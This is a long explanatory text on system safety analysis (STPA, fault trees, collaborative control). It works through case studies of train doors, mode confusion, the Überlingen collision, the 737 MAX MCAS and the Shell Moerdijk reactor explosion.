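If opening the doors is hazardous in a given context, keeping them closed in that context must not be hazardous too. A computer can check this and flag the contexts that fail, but engineers have to resolve the conflicts.

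Thomas's tables for the train pass the test because they already contain the resolutions. Opening the doors of a stopped train in an emergency counts as safe wherever the train is. Keeping the doors closed on a moving train also counts as safe, and a note beside the emergency case gives the assumption that passengers can move to the next car. The tables leave out the doorway when the train is away from a platform. These judgements are mostly sensible, but they are choices between hazards. An analyst who first marks every hazard as worded can see which choices the design depends on.

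The engineers can resolve some of the conflicts by changing the commands. If a door has closed on someone's arm, a new command that opens it a few centimetres would free the arm without letting anyone fall out. For a fire on a moving train, the engineers can design the system to keep the doors closed and stop the train, and provide a way into the next car.

A fire on a train stopped between stations is a harder case. Opening the doors may be the lesser danger, but only if the current in the rails is off and other trains have stopped. The door controller can't cut the current or stop other trains. The term "emergency" is also too broad, since the doors should probably stay closed if the smoke is in the tunnel and not in the train. The designers could give the controller more sensors and rules, or leave the decision to the attendant.

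The table grows quickly with more detail. Adding a variable for which side the platform is on would double it to 24 rows, and a table with ten yes-or-no variables would have 1,024. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025), a study of electric air taxis in UK airspace, identified so many unsafe control actions and requirements that its analysts had to extend the method to manage them.

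### Why a controller would give the wrong command

The final step is to explain how each dangerous command could come about. The handbook also covers correct commands that go wrong on their way to the process. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, sorts the explanations into four classes according to where in the loop the trouble starts. Here they are for doors that open on a moving train:

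| Where the trouble starts | Scenario |
|---|---|
| Controller | The speed signal is correct, but the program treats any speed below 5 km/h as "stopped" |
| Feedback | The wheels lock and slide on a wet rail, so the wheel sensors report zero speed |
| Path of the command | The controller sends no open command, but a wiring fault delivers one to the door motors |
| Process | No command arrives, but a worn latch lets the door slide open |

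In the top two scenarios, nothing is broken. The program follows its specification, and the sensors correctly report that the wheels are not turning. Leveson and Thomas describe the same misleading reading of zero wheel speed in aircraft brakes.

Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, tells analysts to look for solutions at this broad level before going into detail. For instance, a speed measurement that does not depend on the wheels deals with wet rails, ice and a broken wheel sensor together. Thomas reports that in eight years of trials, analysts using the four classes always found scenarios that earlier STPA work had missed, although the classes take longer to teach and learn. An independent trial would be more convincing, because Thomas developed the classes.

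### The attendant as a controller

Analysts apply the same steps to the attendant as to the computer. People need closer analysis, however, and Montes (2016), in *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing*, argued that STPA offered too little guidance on how people contribute to accidents. Montes divides a controller's work into the information available, what the controller detects, the process model, the decision and the action.

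Suppose that a train stops too early, with its front cars at the platform and its rear cars still in the tunnel. The door controller rightly keeps the doors closed. The attendant, who is in the front car, then does the following:

1. **Information:** The window shows a platform, and the panel shows that the doors are closed. Nothing shows where the rear cars are.
2. **Detection:** The attendant notices both facts, and hears passengers banging on the doors.
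3. **Process model:** The attendant concludes that the train is in the station and the controller has failed, as it did twice last month.
4. **Decision:** The procedure is to use the override if the doors stay closed at a platform.
5. **Action:** The attendant turns the key, and all the doors open, including those in the tunnel.

Each stage follows reasonably from the one before, but a passenger in the last car can still step out onto the track. A more careful attendant with the same window and panel would probably have done the same thing, though an investigator could call it human error.

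Leveson and Thomas want analysts to give the real condition as the context of an unsafe control action, such as "while part of the train is outside the station". The attendant's false belief belongs in the scenario, as a cause. If analysts put the belief in the context, the resulting constraint is "do not open the doors when you are wrong about where the train is", which nobody can follow.

The missing feedback matters so much because the override exists for the times when the controller is wrong. The attendant cannot tell a failed controller from a working one, since the doors are closed in both cases. A position light would help only if it used a separate sensor from the controller's. If both used the same sensor and that sensor failed at a platform, the light would be wrong too, and the attendant would leave the doors closed when the override was needed.

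The attendant can also cause harm by doing nothing. Suppose a fire breaks out while the train is stopped between stations. The door controller keeps the doors closed because there is no platform. The attendant waits for it to open them, as it does in stations whenever the alarm sounds. Leveson and Thomas warn that when two controllers share a process, each may leave an action to the other. Researchers have since extended STPA to teams to cover such cases. In a similar aviation example from the handbook, a crew sees a fault light for the brake computer but leaves the computer on because no procedure includes switching it off.

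### From scenarios to requirements

The half-arrived train leads to a requirement for the machine:

> The override panel must show which cars are at the platform, and this information must not come from the door controller's sensors.

The fire leads to a requirement for procedure and training:

> If a burning train has stopped between stations, the attendant opens the doors once the control centre confirms that the current is off and other trains have stopped, without waiting for the door controller. Attendants must practise this with a door controller that is working normally.

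The last sentence matters because an attendant who has practised only with a broken controller has never had to decide that a working one won't help. The procedure also needs a time limit. Leveson and Thomas write "TBD" (to be determined) for such numbers until engineers can supply them, here perhaps from tests of how fast smoke fills a car.

New requirements bring new hazards. The attendant now depends on a radio call, and radios can fail in tunnels. The analysts have to go back, add the control centre to the diagram, and decide what the attendant should do if nobody answers.

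The two scenarios also call for conflicting design changes. If the designers disabled the override whenever any car was outside a station, the half-arrived train would be safe, but the attendant could no longer open the doors of a burning train in a tunnel. If they removed the attendant, there would be no mistaken overrides, but they would need another way to evacuate the train, such as emergency handles for passengers. STPA reveals these consequences, as the design claim requires. It doesn't establish whether the train is safer with an attendant, because that depends on how often each situation occurs.

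### The same doors in a fault tree

Fault trees are designed to estimate how often an unwanted event is likely to occur. Bell Laboratories developed the method in 1961 for the Minuteman missile, to find the combinations of failures that could cause an accidental launch. The analyst puts the unwanted event at the top and works down to its causes, joining them with "or" where one cause is enough and "and" where several must occur together.

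Suppose that the door controller has two position sensors and opens the doors only if both report a platform. A simple tree for "doors open outside a station" then has three branches joined by "or":

- the door lock breaks (*L*);
- both sensors wrongly report a platform (*S*₁ and *S*₂);
- the attendant uses the override by mistake (*A*).

Each branch is a minimal cut set, a smallest combination of events that is enough to cause the event at the top. If the events are rare and independent, the total probability is roughly

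P ≈ P(*L*) + P(*S*₁) × P(*S*₂) + P(*A*)

If, at each stop outside a station, the lock breaks once in ten million times, each sensor is wrong once in 10,000, and the attendant makes a mistake once in 1,000, then the two sensors together contribute one in 100 million. The total probability of the hazard is almost exactly one in 1,000, nearly all of it from the attendant. An engineer can see from this that a stronger lock would be a waste of money. STPA does not rank causes this way, because its analysts assume the worst case and do not estimate likelihood.

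The figure for the attendant is the most important one and also the least reliable. Thomas notes that Boeing tried to measure pilot errors in simulators as early as 1968, and found the work slow and people too complex for accurate numbers. Attendants' errors are also not random. Suppose that one in every 1,000 stops outside a station is half-arrived, and that every attendant makes the mistake at those stops and only there. The average error rate is again one in 1,000. A manager who saw only the average might order more training, even though the problem should be fixed with a better panel.

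Multiplying the sensor probabilities is also risky because it assumes that nothing affects both sensors at once. Engineers made this assumption about the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had a primary and a backup O-ring to seal a joint in its booster rocket. In 1986, cold weather and mechanical pressure affected both rings, and they failed together.

For the fire, an analyst would draw another tree with "passengers cannot get out" at the top. The analyst would readily include jammed doors, dead motors and a loss of power, but none of these happens in the scenario above. A good analyst might add a box for "attendant waits for the controller", but the method includes no procedure for identifying this cause. Thomas reproduces a real fault tree for avoiding aircraft collisions that leaves out the possibility that an alert appears and the air traffic controller doesn't notice it.

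For these doors it would make sense to use STPA to find the scenarios and a fault tree for the lock and the sensors, whose failure rates engineers can measure. Leveson and Thomas make the stronger claim that in every comparison STPA found all the causes the older methods found, and more, at lower cost. But they developed the method, and Leveson concedes that published comparisons with HAZOP have methodological weaknesses, apart from one careful trial at a fertiliser plant.

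### Standards and current practice

STPA now has a formal standard. SAE International, which writes engineering standards for vehicles and aircraft, issued its first guidance on the method in February 2022. The revised edition, *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Recommended Practices for Evaluations of Safety-Critical Systems* (2023), applies to any industry, and SAE International added an appendix on human-machine interaction in September 2023.

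These documents advise on how to do an STPA, while SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (J3307, 2025) specifies what one must contain. It defines the terms, steps and expected results, so a government can require an STPA in a defence contract and refer to an agreed definition. Vernacchia, who chaired the task force, reports in *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (2025) that practitioners from more than 47 companies spent five years on it. The standard requires teams to document the results of every sub-step, which makes omissions easier to spot but can't guarantee that the team thought of a case like the half-arrived train.

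Other standards refer to STPA as one method among several. MIT's *STPA in Industry Standards and Processes* (2024) lists documents, some of them still drafts at the time, for cars, aircraft, defence, nuclear power, medical devices and computer security. Documents that mention STPA do not always require it.

Leveson reports that the method is widely used in aviation, defence and the car industry, and less in process plants. Researchers are also applying it in newer areas. A May 2025 thesis listed by MIT applied it to automated high-speed trains and found dangerous scenarios in which no component fails. *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025) uses it to study how people could lose control of AI systems.

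*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a project in which aviation experts learned STPA and tried it on real aircraft systems. About 20 experts from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) took part, together with colleagues from NASA and from European, Brazilian and international aviation bodies. They found flaws that independent teams using existing methods had missed. Most also believed STPA would have caught the Boeing 737 Max's problems with automation and human factors more reliably than current practice.

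Finding real flaws is stronger evidence than the opinions the experts formed about the 737 Max after the crashes. The project did not cover a full certification, and Thomas co-wrote both the report and the STPA handbook. The report is not FAA policy.

When it appeared, the FAA had no guidance for companies that wanted to submit an STPA, and its own staff had no sufficiently specific criteria for judging one. The experts also pointed out a poor incentive, because a manufacturer that gives regulators a more thorough analysis may raise concerns they would not otherwise have examined, and so face a longer certification than a competitor that used the older methods.

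## When pilots and automation act on different pictures

Pilots can have a false picture of the automation itself, just as the attendant on the half-arrived train had a false picture of where the train was. An airliner's autopilot has many modes, and the same setting can have a different effect in each. Mode confusion is an operator's false belief about which mode the automation is in. A confused pilot may read the instruments correctly and follow a sound procedure, but one meant for an aircraft in a different state.

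### How mode confusion develops

Suppose an airliner is descending in a mode that follows the flight plan stored in its computer. The plan has it level off at 8,000 feet and stay there until it has crossed a busy departure route. Air traffic control has cleared the crew to descend to 5,000 feet after the crossing, so the pilot has already set 5,000 on the autopilot's control panel.

An aircraft is slightly above its planned descent path, so the pilot presses a button to steepen the descent. The button also switches the autopilot to a mode that descends straight to the altitude set on the panel, without the planned level-off at 8,000 feet. The display shows the new mode's name and briefly draws a green box around it, but the pilot is answering a radio call and misses the change. Still expecting the aircraft to level off, the pilot turns to a checklist. Every part of the autopilot is working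 as designed, and the aircraft continues down through the departing traffic.

Both of the pilot's errors are common. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) reported Boeing research in which some pilots wrongly assumed that all vertical navigation modes take their target altitude from the flight plan. Pilots also missed 30–40% of the mode changes that the display highlighted with a green box. Most missed changes presumably do no harm, because the new mode is the one the pilot wanted, so pilots rarely find out how many they miss.

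The accident most often credited with drawing attention to the problem happened in April 1994, when an Airbus A300 crashed on approach to Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 people. The first officer had accidentally selected the go-around mode, which makes the aircraft climb away from the runway. The captain noticed, but the crew failed to cancel it. They then switched on the autopilot, which trimmed the nose up while the first officer pushed the control column forward to keep descending. The crew knew the aircraft was in go-around mode, but they apparently did not know how the autopilot would respond when a pilot pushed against it.

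Airlines at first relied mainly on policies, procedures and training to prevent mode confusion. Bishop, Harrington and colleagues (2023) instead looked for its causes in the design, in *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion*. They tailored STPA to systems in which people and automation both act as controllers, and illustrated it on the Boeing 777 autopilot. They aimed to find where the pilot's model of the automation might differ from its actual state, and which feedback would prevent this.

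In the descent example, the unsafe control action is that the pilot does not stop the descent at 8,000 feet while the autopilot is using the panel altitude. Analysts then ask what belief would make this inaction sensible and what could have produced that belief. The possible causes here are a button with two effects, a highlight that soon disappears, and a display that shows the mode but not its target. One resulting requirement might be that the display always shows the altitude at which the aircraft will level off. A pilot who missed the mode change could then still notice the wrong altitude, even several minutes later.

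### Two orders for one crew

Mode confusion involves one crew and its own automation. With more controllers, each can have a reasonable picture of its own part and still be wrong about what the others are doing.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 freighter from Bergamo to Brussels were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. An air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Each aircraft also carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of air traffic control.

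TCAS picks up signals from other aircraft and predicts their paths. At this height it warns the crew of traffic about 48 seconds before the closest approach. At about 35 seconds it issues a resolution advisory, an order to climb or descend. The two aircraft's computers coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". The pilots have to fly the manoeuvre themselves.

Germany's air accident bureau reconstructed the final minutes from the flight recorders, radar and radio recordings. These are the main events in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

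| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:33:24 | An alarm warns the neighbouring control centre in Karlsruhe, whose staff then try eleven times to phone Zurich |
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The Zurich controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 21:34:56 | The Tupolev's crew begin to descend. TCAS tells them to climb and tells the freighter to descend |
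| 21:35:03 | The Zurich controller repeats the order to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS tells the freighter to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | The freighter's crew report a "TCAS descent", but the Zurich controller does not hear them |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on board the two aircraft died.

The air traffic controller saw on his radar that the Tupolev had started down. He believed this had solved the problem and turned to a second workstation, where a delayed Airbus was calling on another frequency. As far as he knew, the freighter was still at 36,000 feet, because TCAS did not send its advisories to the ground and the call from the Airbus overlapped with the freighter's report.

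The Tupolev's crew believed that the air traffic controller had seen both aircraft and chosen a solution. A copilot with no official duties on the flight pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, but the pilot in command replied that the controller was "guiding us down". The crew did not consider that the other aircraft was very likely receiving a TCAS instruction to descend. The freighter's crew followed TCAS correctly and had no way of knowing that the Tupolev's crew were not doing so. TCAS had no information about the controller's order to descend.

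Either order alone would probably have prevented the collision. The BFU concluded that the air traffic controller's instruction, though late, would have done so if TCAS had not reacted. It also assumed that the Tupolev's crew would have obeyed TCAS if nobody had already told them to descend. The conflict between the orders was partly bad luck. TCAS sent the freighter down because the freighter was about 50 feet lower than the Tupolev. If the Tupolev had been lower, TCAS and the air traffic controller would both have told its crew to descend.

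The missing feedback also had organisational causes. A second air traffic controller had gone to rest, a practice the company's managers had tolerated for years. Technicians working on the radar system had disabled the visual conflict alert, which would have warned of the danger about two and a half minutes before the collision. The controller did not know it was off. Karlsruhe could not get through because the main telephone lines were out of use until less than a minute before the collision.

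The rules were also unclear about whether air traffic control or TCAS took priority. The Tupolev's operations manual described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions, but another passage prohibited manoeuvres contrary to a TCAS advisory. The international rules left the choice to the pilot's judgement. The BFU considered that this discretion defeated the purpose of TCAS, which works only if all crews comply with its advisories.

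In October 2002 the BFU recommended requiring pilots to follow TCAS even when air traffic control orders otherwise, unless doing so is too dangerous. The International Civil Aviation Organization later adopted this rule. The rule establishes which order a crew should follow, but controllers still depend on the crew to tell them about an advisory, and spoken reports can come late or get lost. The BFU therefore also called for aircraft to transmit advisories to the ground automatically. For Zurich it recommended having at least two air traffic controllers on active duty at all times.

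Engineers changed the TCAS software as well. The old version could reverse its advisories during a manoeuvre, but not while the two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in height. *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), a guide for pilots from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, lists this flaw as a contributing factor at Überlingen and in an earlier case in Japan. The new version monitors whether crews follow their advisories, which gives TCAS feedback it had lacked.

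A change that helps when one pilot disobeys could do harm when both comply. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) describes an evaluation of both situations that used more than eight million simulated encounters based on real flight tracks. A later edition of the guide, EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2014), gives the European deadlines for installing the new software as March 2012 for new large aircraft and December 2015 for existing ones. The second deadline was more than 13 years after the accident.

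### An automatic function the crew did not know about

In October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing 189 people. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. On both flights, a function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had added it to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s when the nose was pointing too high (Creedy, 2019, *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*).

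MCAS worked by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The aircraft had two sensors for the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one of them at a time. On the Lion Air flight the loop ran like this:

1. The sensor on the captain's side gave a reading about 21 degrees too high.
2. MCAS moved the stabiliser to bring the nose down.
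3. The captain used a switch on the control column to move the stabiliser back.
4. A few seconds after the captain released the switch, MCAS acted again, because the reading was still too high.
5. This happened more than twenty times before the crew lost control.

The software's process model therefore represented the nose as dangerously high when it was not. The pilots could tell that something kept pushing the nose down, but their mental model of the aircraft did not include MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals. The same faulty sensor set off a stall warning and made the captain's speed and altitude readings differ from the first officer's. The crew faced several alarming symptoms with no indication that these shared a cause. An alert that should have warned them that the two sensors disagreed did not work on this aircraft.

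Information also failed to pass from one crew to the next. *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, found that the previous flight had suffered similar problems after mechanics installed the faulty sensor. That crew had stopped the movements by switching off the electric motor that drives the stabiliser. They did not fully describe the problems in the aircraft's log, and the fault remained.

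Boeing's safety analysis relied on the crew as part of the protection against an MCAS error. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) examines the assumptions behind this, including how soon pilots would recognise and react to a flight-control failure. Boeing expected them to respond within seconds, as they would to other stabiliser faults, and did not allow for a crew who were also dealing with several other warnings.

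After the first crash, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration reminded pilots how to switch off the stabiliser motor. The Ethiopian crew switched it off, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. They had the information that the Lion Air crew lacked, but they had no workable way to use it at that speed.

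Boeing then changed the software so that MCAS turns on only if both sensors agree, acts only once in response to a wrong reading, and never moves the stabiliser further than pilots can counter with the control column. The company also updated its manuals and training. These changes deal with both the false process model and the crew's lack of control, so they are better than a warning alone.

The methods for checking such designs have been slower to change. *Limitations of Commercial Aviation Safety Assessment Standards* (Rose, 2024) points out that the industry formalised them in the 1990s, and agencies, academics and standards bodies knew of their weaknesses before the crashes. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, NASA, 2025) explains one gap. Analysts must state how they expect a crew to respond to each failure, but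 the industry has no agreed document on how to justify those expectations. After the crashes, regulators asked two SAE International committees to address the problem, and a first report was in draft by 2024.

The remedy for Überlingen requires pilots to obey TCAS, while the remedy for the MAX gives them more power to overrule MCAS. The two are consistent because each favours the side with the better information. The BFU observed that a pilot has no better basis for a decision than TCAS can provide, especially at night with seconds left. MCAS relied on one sensor, while the pilots had two sets of instruments, which disagreed. Jalaeian and colleagues cite the MAX in support of the rule that users must always be able to take full control, but this rule would be risky for a crew with a TCAS advisory. If they used that freedom to disobey the advisory, they would endanger a second aircraft whose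 pilots are relying on them to comply.

### Commands that are safe only separately

Überlingen involved two crews, two computers and an air traffic controller, and their roles changed during the night. Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023), in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, call this kind of interaction collaborative control. They describe nine features of it, most of them familiar from human teams. Events at Überlingen can illustrate all nine:

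| Feature | Meaning | At Überlingen |
|---|---|---|
| Lateral coordination | Controllers at the same level arrange their actions directly | The TCAS computers chose opposite directions |
| Cognitive alignment | Controllers keep their process models consistent | The people involved had different pictures of who was descending |
| Mutually closing control loops | One controller helps another to complete a loop | The air traffic controller depended on pilots to report their TCAS manoeuvres |
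| Shared authority | Several controllers can command the same process | TCAS and the air traffic controller both gave the Tupolev orders |
| Transfer of authority | One controller hands control to another | The freighter's copilot gave the captain the controls and left his seat |
| Dynamic authority | The right to command changes with the situation | A TCAS advisory was meant to override orders from the ground |
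| Dynamic hierarchy | The ranking of controllers changes | The air traffic controller took on some of the absent supervisor's duties |
| Dynamic membership | Controllers join or leave | The second air traffic controller went to rest |
| Dynamic connectivity | Links between controllers appear or disappear | The telephone lines to other centres went down |

Kopeikin and colleagues also classify the structure of such groups, for example by whether the controllers were designed together or first interact in operation. They applied the scheme to 101 interactions described in the aerospace literature. Systems not yet in service tended to have more of the nine features than systems already in use. The sample is not representative, as they acknowledge, but it suggests that designers want machines to work in teams in ways that current safety methods were not built to analyse.

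Ordinary STPA examines one controller's command at a time. The extension that Kopeikin developed, STPA-Teaming, examines combinations. Überlingen again provides a simple case. Suppose that each aircraft can either descend or stay level:

| Tupolev descends | Freighter descends | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Both stay at the same height and may collide |
| Yes | No | They pass safely |
| No | Yes | They pass safely |
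| Yes | Yes | Both lose height together and may collide |

Neither descent is dangerous on its own. An analyst using ordinary STPA could still record the last row by adding the context "while the freighter is also descending" to the Tupolev's command. But the analyst would have to think of that context, whereas the new method lists every combination.

The lists soon become long. If *n* controllers can each give or withhold *m* commands, the number of combinations is

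2^(*n* × *m*)

If each command can be either given or not given, two controllers with two commands each can produce 16 combinations, and three controllers with four commands each can produce 4,096. Timing adds more cases, such as one controller starting a command before another has finished a different one. Kopeikin and colleagues therefore use an algorithm that starts with abstract combinations, so analysts can discard the harmless ones and break down only the rest. For each dangerous combination, analysts then use the nine features to look for causes, such as a gap in authority or a handover that one side missed.

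An example that Kopeikin and colleagues take from an earlier study shows how such causes can arise without any obvious mistake. Software proposes plans for a fleet of drones, and an operator approves them. If the software revises its plan too often, the operator has to keep restarting the review and may approve a plan that no longer suits the mission. The fleet can end up without a usable plan even though frequent updates and careful reviews are both good practice.

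The main case study is in Kopeikin's 2024 doctoral thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*. Kopeikin applied the method to crewed and uncrewed aircraft working as a team, and found causal factors that a previous hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This is encouraging, but a second analysis of a complicated design often finds something new, and this one was done by the method's developer. A fairer test would give the same design to two equally experienced teams, with only one using the extension. Neogi and colleagues add that analysts still rely partly on rules of thumb to find new scenarios, and would benefit from a general template for the control structure.

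### New aircraft and untried roles

A tiltrotor's rotors point upwards for hovering and forwards for fast flight. Most pilots have trained on either helicopters or aeroplanes, so they bring different mental models to the same controls, and their old habits can cause trouble. Basnight (2025), in *The Use of System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) on Novel Tiltrotor Aircraft*, examined two accidents involving the MV-22B Osprey, a military tiltrotor, and then used STPA to look for possible mode confusion in a new design. The analysis covers both the pilot's commands and the flight computer's, including those that engage automatic rotor tilting.

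Electric vertical take-off aircraft, many intended as air taxis, change the pilot's job further. They are meant to fly at low altitude over cities with one pilot or none. Neogi and colleagues note that all current designs use indirect flight control, in which a computer interprets the pilot's inputs. In some proposed control schemes, moving the same control sideways commands a sideways speed in the hover but a bank angle in faster flight. Designers have also proposed an automatic hover mode, because test aircraft were hard to control during the change from forward flight to hover. Depending on the design, this mode might engage by itself below a certain speed, so the pilot would have to keep checking whether it had.

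This is an example of what Neogi and colleagues call a mismatch between authority and responsibility. The automation has the authority to act, but the pilot is responsible for the result and must therefore monitor the automation. Monitoring takes time and information, which designers can easily forget to provide.

Researchers at Pennsylvania State University, working for NASA, tested several forms of monitoring in a simulated drone service that delivered cookies. Five electric vehicles made 60 flights in a day, and one had a weak battery that would eventually leave it unable to finish a flight. No form of monitoring detected the problem perfectly. Accuracy depended on when the checks took place and which team members had the relevant information. Checks also increased everyone's workload, and busy team members tended to delay them until it was too late. In real operations, a missed check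 usually goes unnoticed because nothing was wrong that time.

Neogi and colleagues nevertheless expect these aircraft to depend on people in unforeseen situations for some time. They cite a 2013 review of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment faults were a threat in 55% of these incidents, and in more than 45% of those cases the crew had no checklist or procedure for the fault. This supports the participation claim, because the pilots had to work out a response that designers had not written down. However, the review covers only pilots' successes and leaves out the accidents they cause.

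The new aircraft may also give pilots less chance to help. Neogi and colleagues doubt that a pilot could do much to recover if the computer that controls the rotors of an eight-rotor aircraft failed. They argue that before designers rely on a pilot to correct a fault, they should check that the pilot would have enough time, skill and awareness of the situation. Otherwise the safety analysis would repeat the mistaken assumption made for the 737 MAX, that pilots would correct the fault.

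Investigators have studied human error far more than the ordinary actions people take to keep systems safe, so there is little data on what would be lost if a design removed those actions. Researchers also do not understand well how dividing tasks between people and automation affects people's ability to cope with surprises. Neogi and colleagues want engineers and specialists in human behaviour to study these questions together, and warn that standards cannot settle them until the research is done.

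Since no analysis will find every hazard, they recommend introducing the aircraft in stages, beginning with work such as fighting wildfires and hurricane relief, where the public benefit may justify an unknown risk. Operators would collect data and look for signs of trouble before moving on to uses that tolerate less risk. This is sensible, but the results may not transfer completely. Firefighting crews could learn a lot about the aircraft's faults while meeting few of the conditions of an air taxi service, such as dense traffic and dozens of routine, uneventful flights a day.

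## Operators, alarms and automatic trips in process plants

Designers of refineries and chemical plants also rely on people to correct faults, and many of their safety calculations include the probability that an operator will fail to respond to an alarm. Whether that probability is meaningful depends on how the plant divides work between its control system, its operators and its automatic trips.

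Take a tank in which steam heats a liquid to 80°C.

1. The process control system opens and closes the steam valve to keep the temperature near 80°C.
2. At 90°C an alarm sounds, and the operator should find the cause and reduce the steam.
3. At 100°C an automatic trip shuts off the steam without waiting for anyone.
4. If the pressure still builds up, a mechanical relief valve opens.

The operator's time to act is the time the temperature takes to rise from 90°C to 100°C. This is 20 minutes at half a degree per minute and two minutes at five degrees per minute. According to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, every alarm should have a defined response and be set at a level that leaves the operator enough time to carry it out.

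Engineers could set the trip lower and not rely on the operator, but this would cause more unnecessary shutdowns. Each shutdown costs money and leads to a restart, which is often more dangerous than steady running and tends to be the least automated part of plant operation.

### The restart at Shell Moerdijk

On 3 June 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, while operators were restarting it after maintenance. The Dutch Safety Board (Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid) investigated and published its findings in *Explosies MSPO2 Shell Moerdijk* (2015). Leveson's *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident* reworked those findings using CAST, an accident analysis method that, like STPA, builds on STAMP.

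The unit had two reactors filled with catalyst pellets, which workers replaced every three or four years. Before production could resume, the operators had to wet the new pellets by pumping a liquid, ethylbenzene, through the reactors, and then heat the liquid. The liquid also carried heat away, so any pellets that stayed dry could become very hot. To keep all the pellets wet, the operators needed steady flows of ethylbenzene and nitrogen in the right proportions.

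Everyone at Shell believed that ethylbenzene would not react with the catalyst. KIVI's *Explosions at Shell Moerdijk*, a summary from the Dutch engineering institute, traces this belief to a 1977 test on the catalyst then in use. Shell later switched to another catalyst, and in 2011 the manufacturer of that catalyst changed the production process, which left considerably more hexavalent chromium compounds in the pellets. The safety sheet listed the new composition but did not mention that it had changed. When Shell screened the catalyst for risks in 2014, its staff assumed that the properties had not changed and ran no laboratory tests.

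| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:15 | The panel operator starts pumping ethylbenzene through the unit |
| 20:56 | The operator starts heating it |
| 21:00 | The flow to reactor 2 becomes unstable. The operator thinks the temperature is rising too slowly |
| About 21:30 | The operator adds more heat |
| 22:16 | A high liquid level triggers a trip that closes the gas outlet |
| About 22:47 | The pressure starts to climb from 7 bar to more than 93 bar |
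| 22:48 | A temperature alarm sounds, 23 seconds before the explosion |
| 22:48:26 | Reactor 2 explodes, and a separation vessel follows 20 seconds later |

In the dry patches, the hot pellets had begun to react with the ethylbenzene. The heat from this reaction set off another, which produced gas. The gas normally left through a flare, a burner for waste gas. The trip had worked as designed and closed the path to the flare to keep flammable liquid out of it, so the gas could not escape. The explosion threw debris up to 800 metres, and burning pellets hit two workers nearby.

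In hindsight, the operators seem to have done almost everything wrong. They started heating too early, added heat to a reactor that was already overheating, did not respond to alarms and left the gas outlet closed. Leveson asks why each of these decisions made sense to them.

The plant's design data specified a heating rate of 30°C per hour and a nitrogen flow of 475 kilograms per hour. The work instructions, which operators had written, contained neither figure, so the operators and a process engineer agreed on a heating rate of 50°C per hour. Their screens showed the temperatures but not how fast they were rising, and the reactor had too few sensors to detect the hot spots. Levels and pressures had also swung during earlier restarts, so the operators regarded the swings, and the alarms that came with them, as normal.

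The panel operator and the team leader were experienced at running the unit, but neither had restarted it after a catalyst change. The control system gave them little help because Shell had configured it only for normal production. During the restart they had to adjust several flows by hand, each of which affected the others. This is an example of the left-over principle, since the computer ran the steady phase and the rare, unstable one was left to people.

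Shell trained its operators to "Stabilize, Slowdown, and Stop" whenever the process went outside its limits. According to Aerossurance's *Moerdijk Explosion*, which summarises the official report, the operators had chances to do this but did not take them. However, Shell's rules also allowed them to continue a start-up outside its limits if this was not dangerous, and to judge that, they had to know why the readings were abnormal. Such an exception gives no protection when the whole company believes that dangerous deviations cannot happen.

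An automated restart would have helped with the operators' lack of practice. It could probably have kept the flows steadier and the heating slower, and wet pellets would have stayed cooler. Leveson notes that the control system had most of the information it needed to do this. But its programmers would have shared the company's mistaken belief that ethylbenzene was harmless, so they would have had no reason to include a response to a runaway reaction.

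### Devices that worked, and protection that was missing

Leveson finds that none of the physical controls failed until the vessels burst. The problem was that engineers had designed the safety devices for other events.

| Device | Purpose | On the night |
|---|---|---|
| Trip on high liquid level | Keep liquid out of the flare | Closed the gas outlet as designed and trapped the gas |
| Relief valves | Release pressure after a fault in the hydrogen supply | Could not release the gas fast enough |
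| Emergency depressuring | Lower the pressure over half an hour, when an operator activates it | Nobody activated it, and it would probably have made no difference |
| Manual shutdown switches | Stop all or part of the unit | Nobody used them |
| Temperature alarm | Warn of overheating | Sounded 23 seconds before the explosion |

The designers had estimated that a runaway reaction would raise the pressure by a few bar and the temperature to no more than about 74°C. Shell had evidence against this estimate from two earlier runaways, which Aerossurance reports occurred at Moerdijk itself in 1999 and at a Shell joint venture in Nanhai, China, in 2010. The temperature at Nanhai was hundreds of degrees higher than the estimate, but nobody revised the estimate or the safety devices that depended on it.

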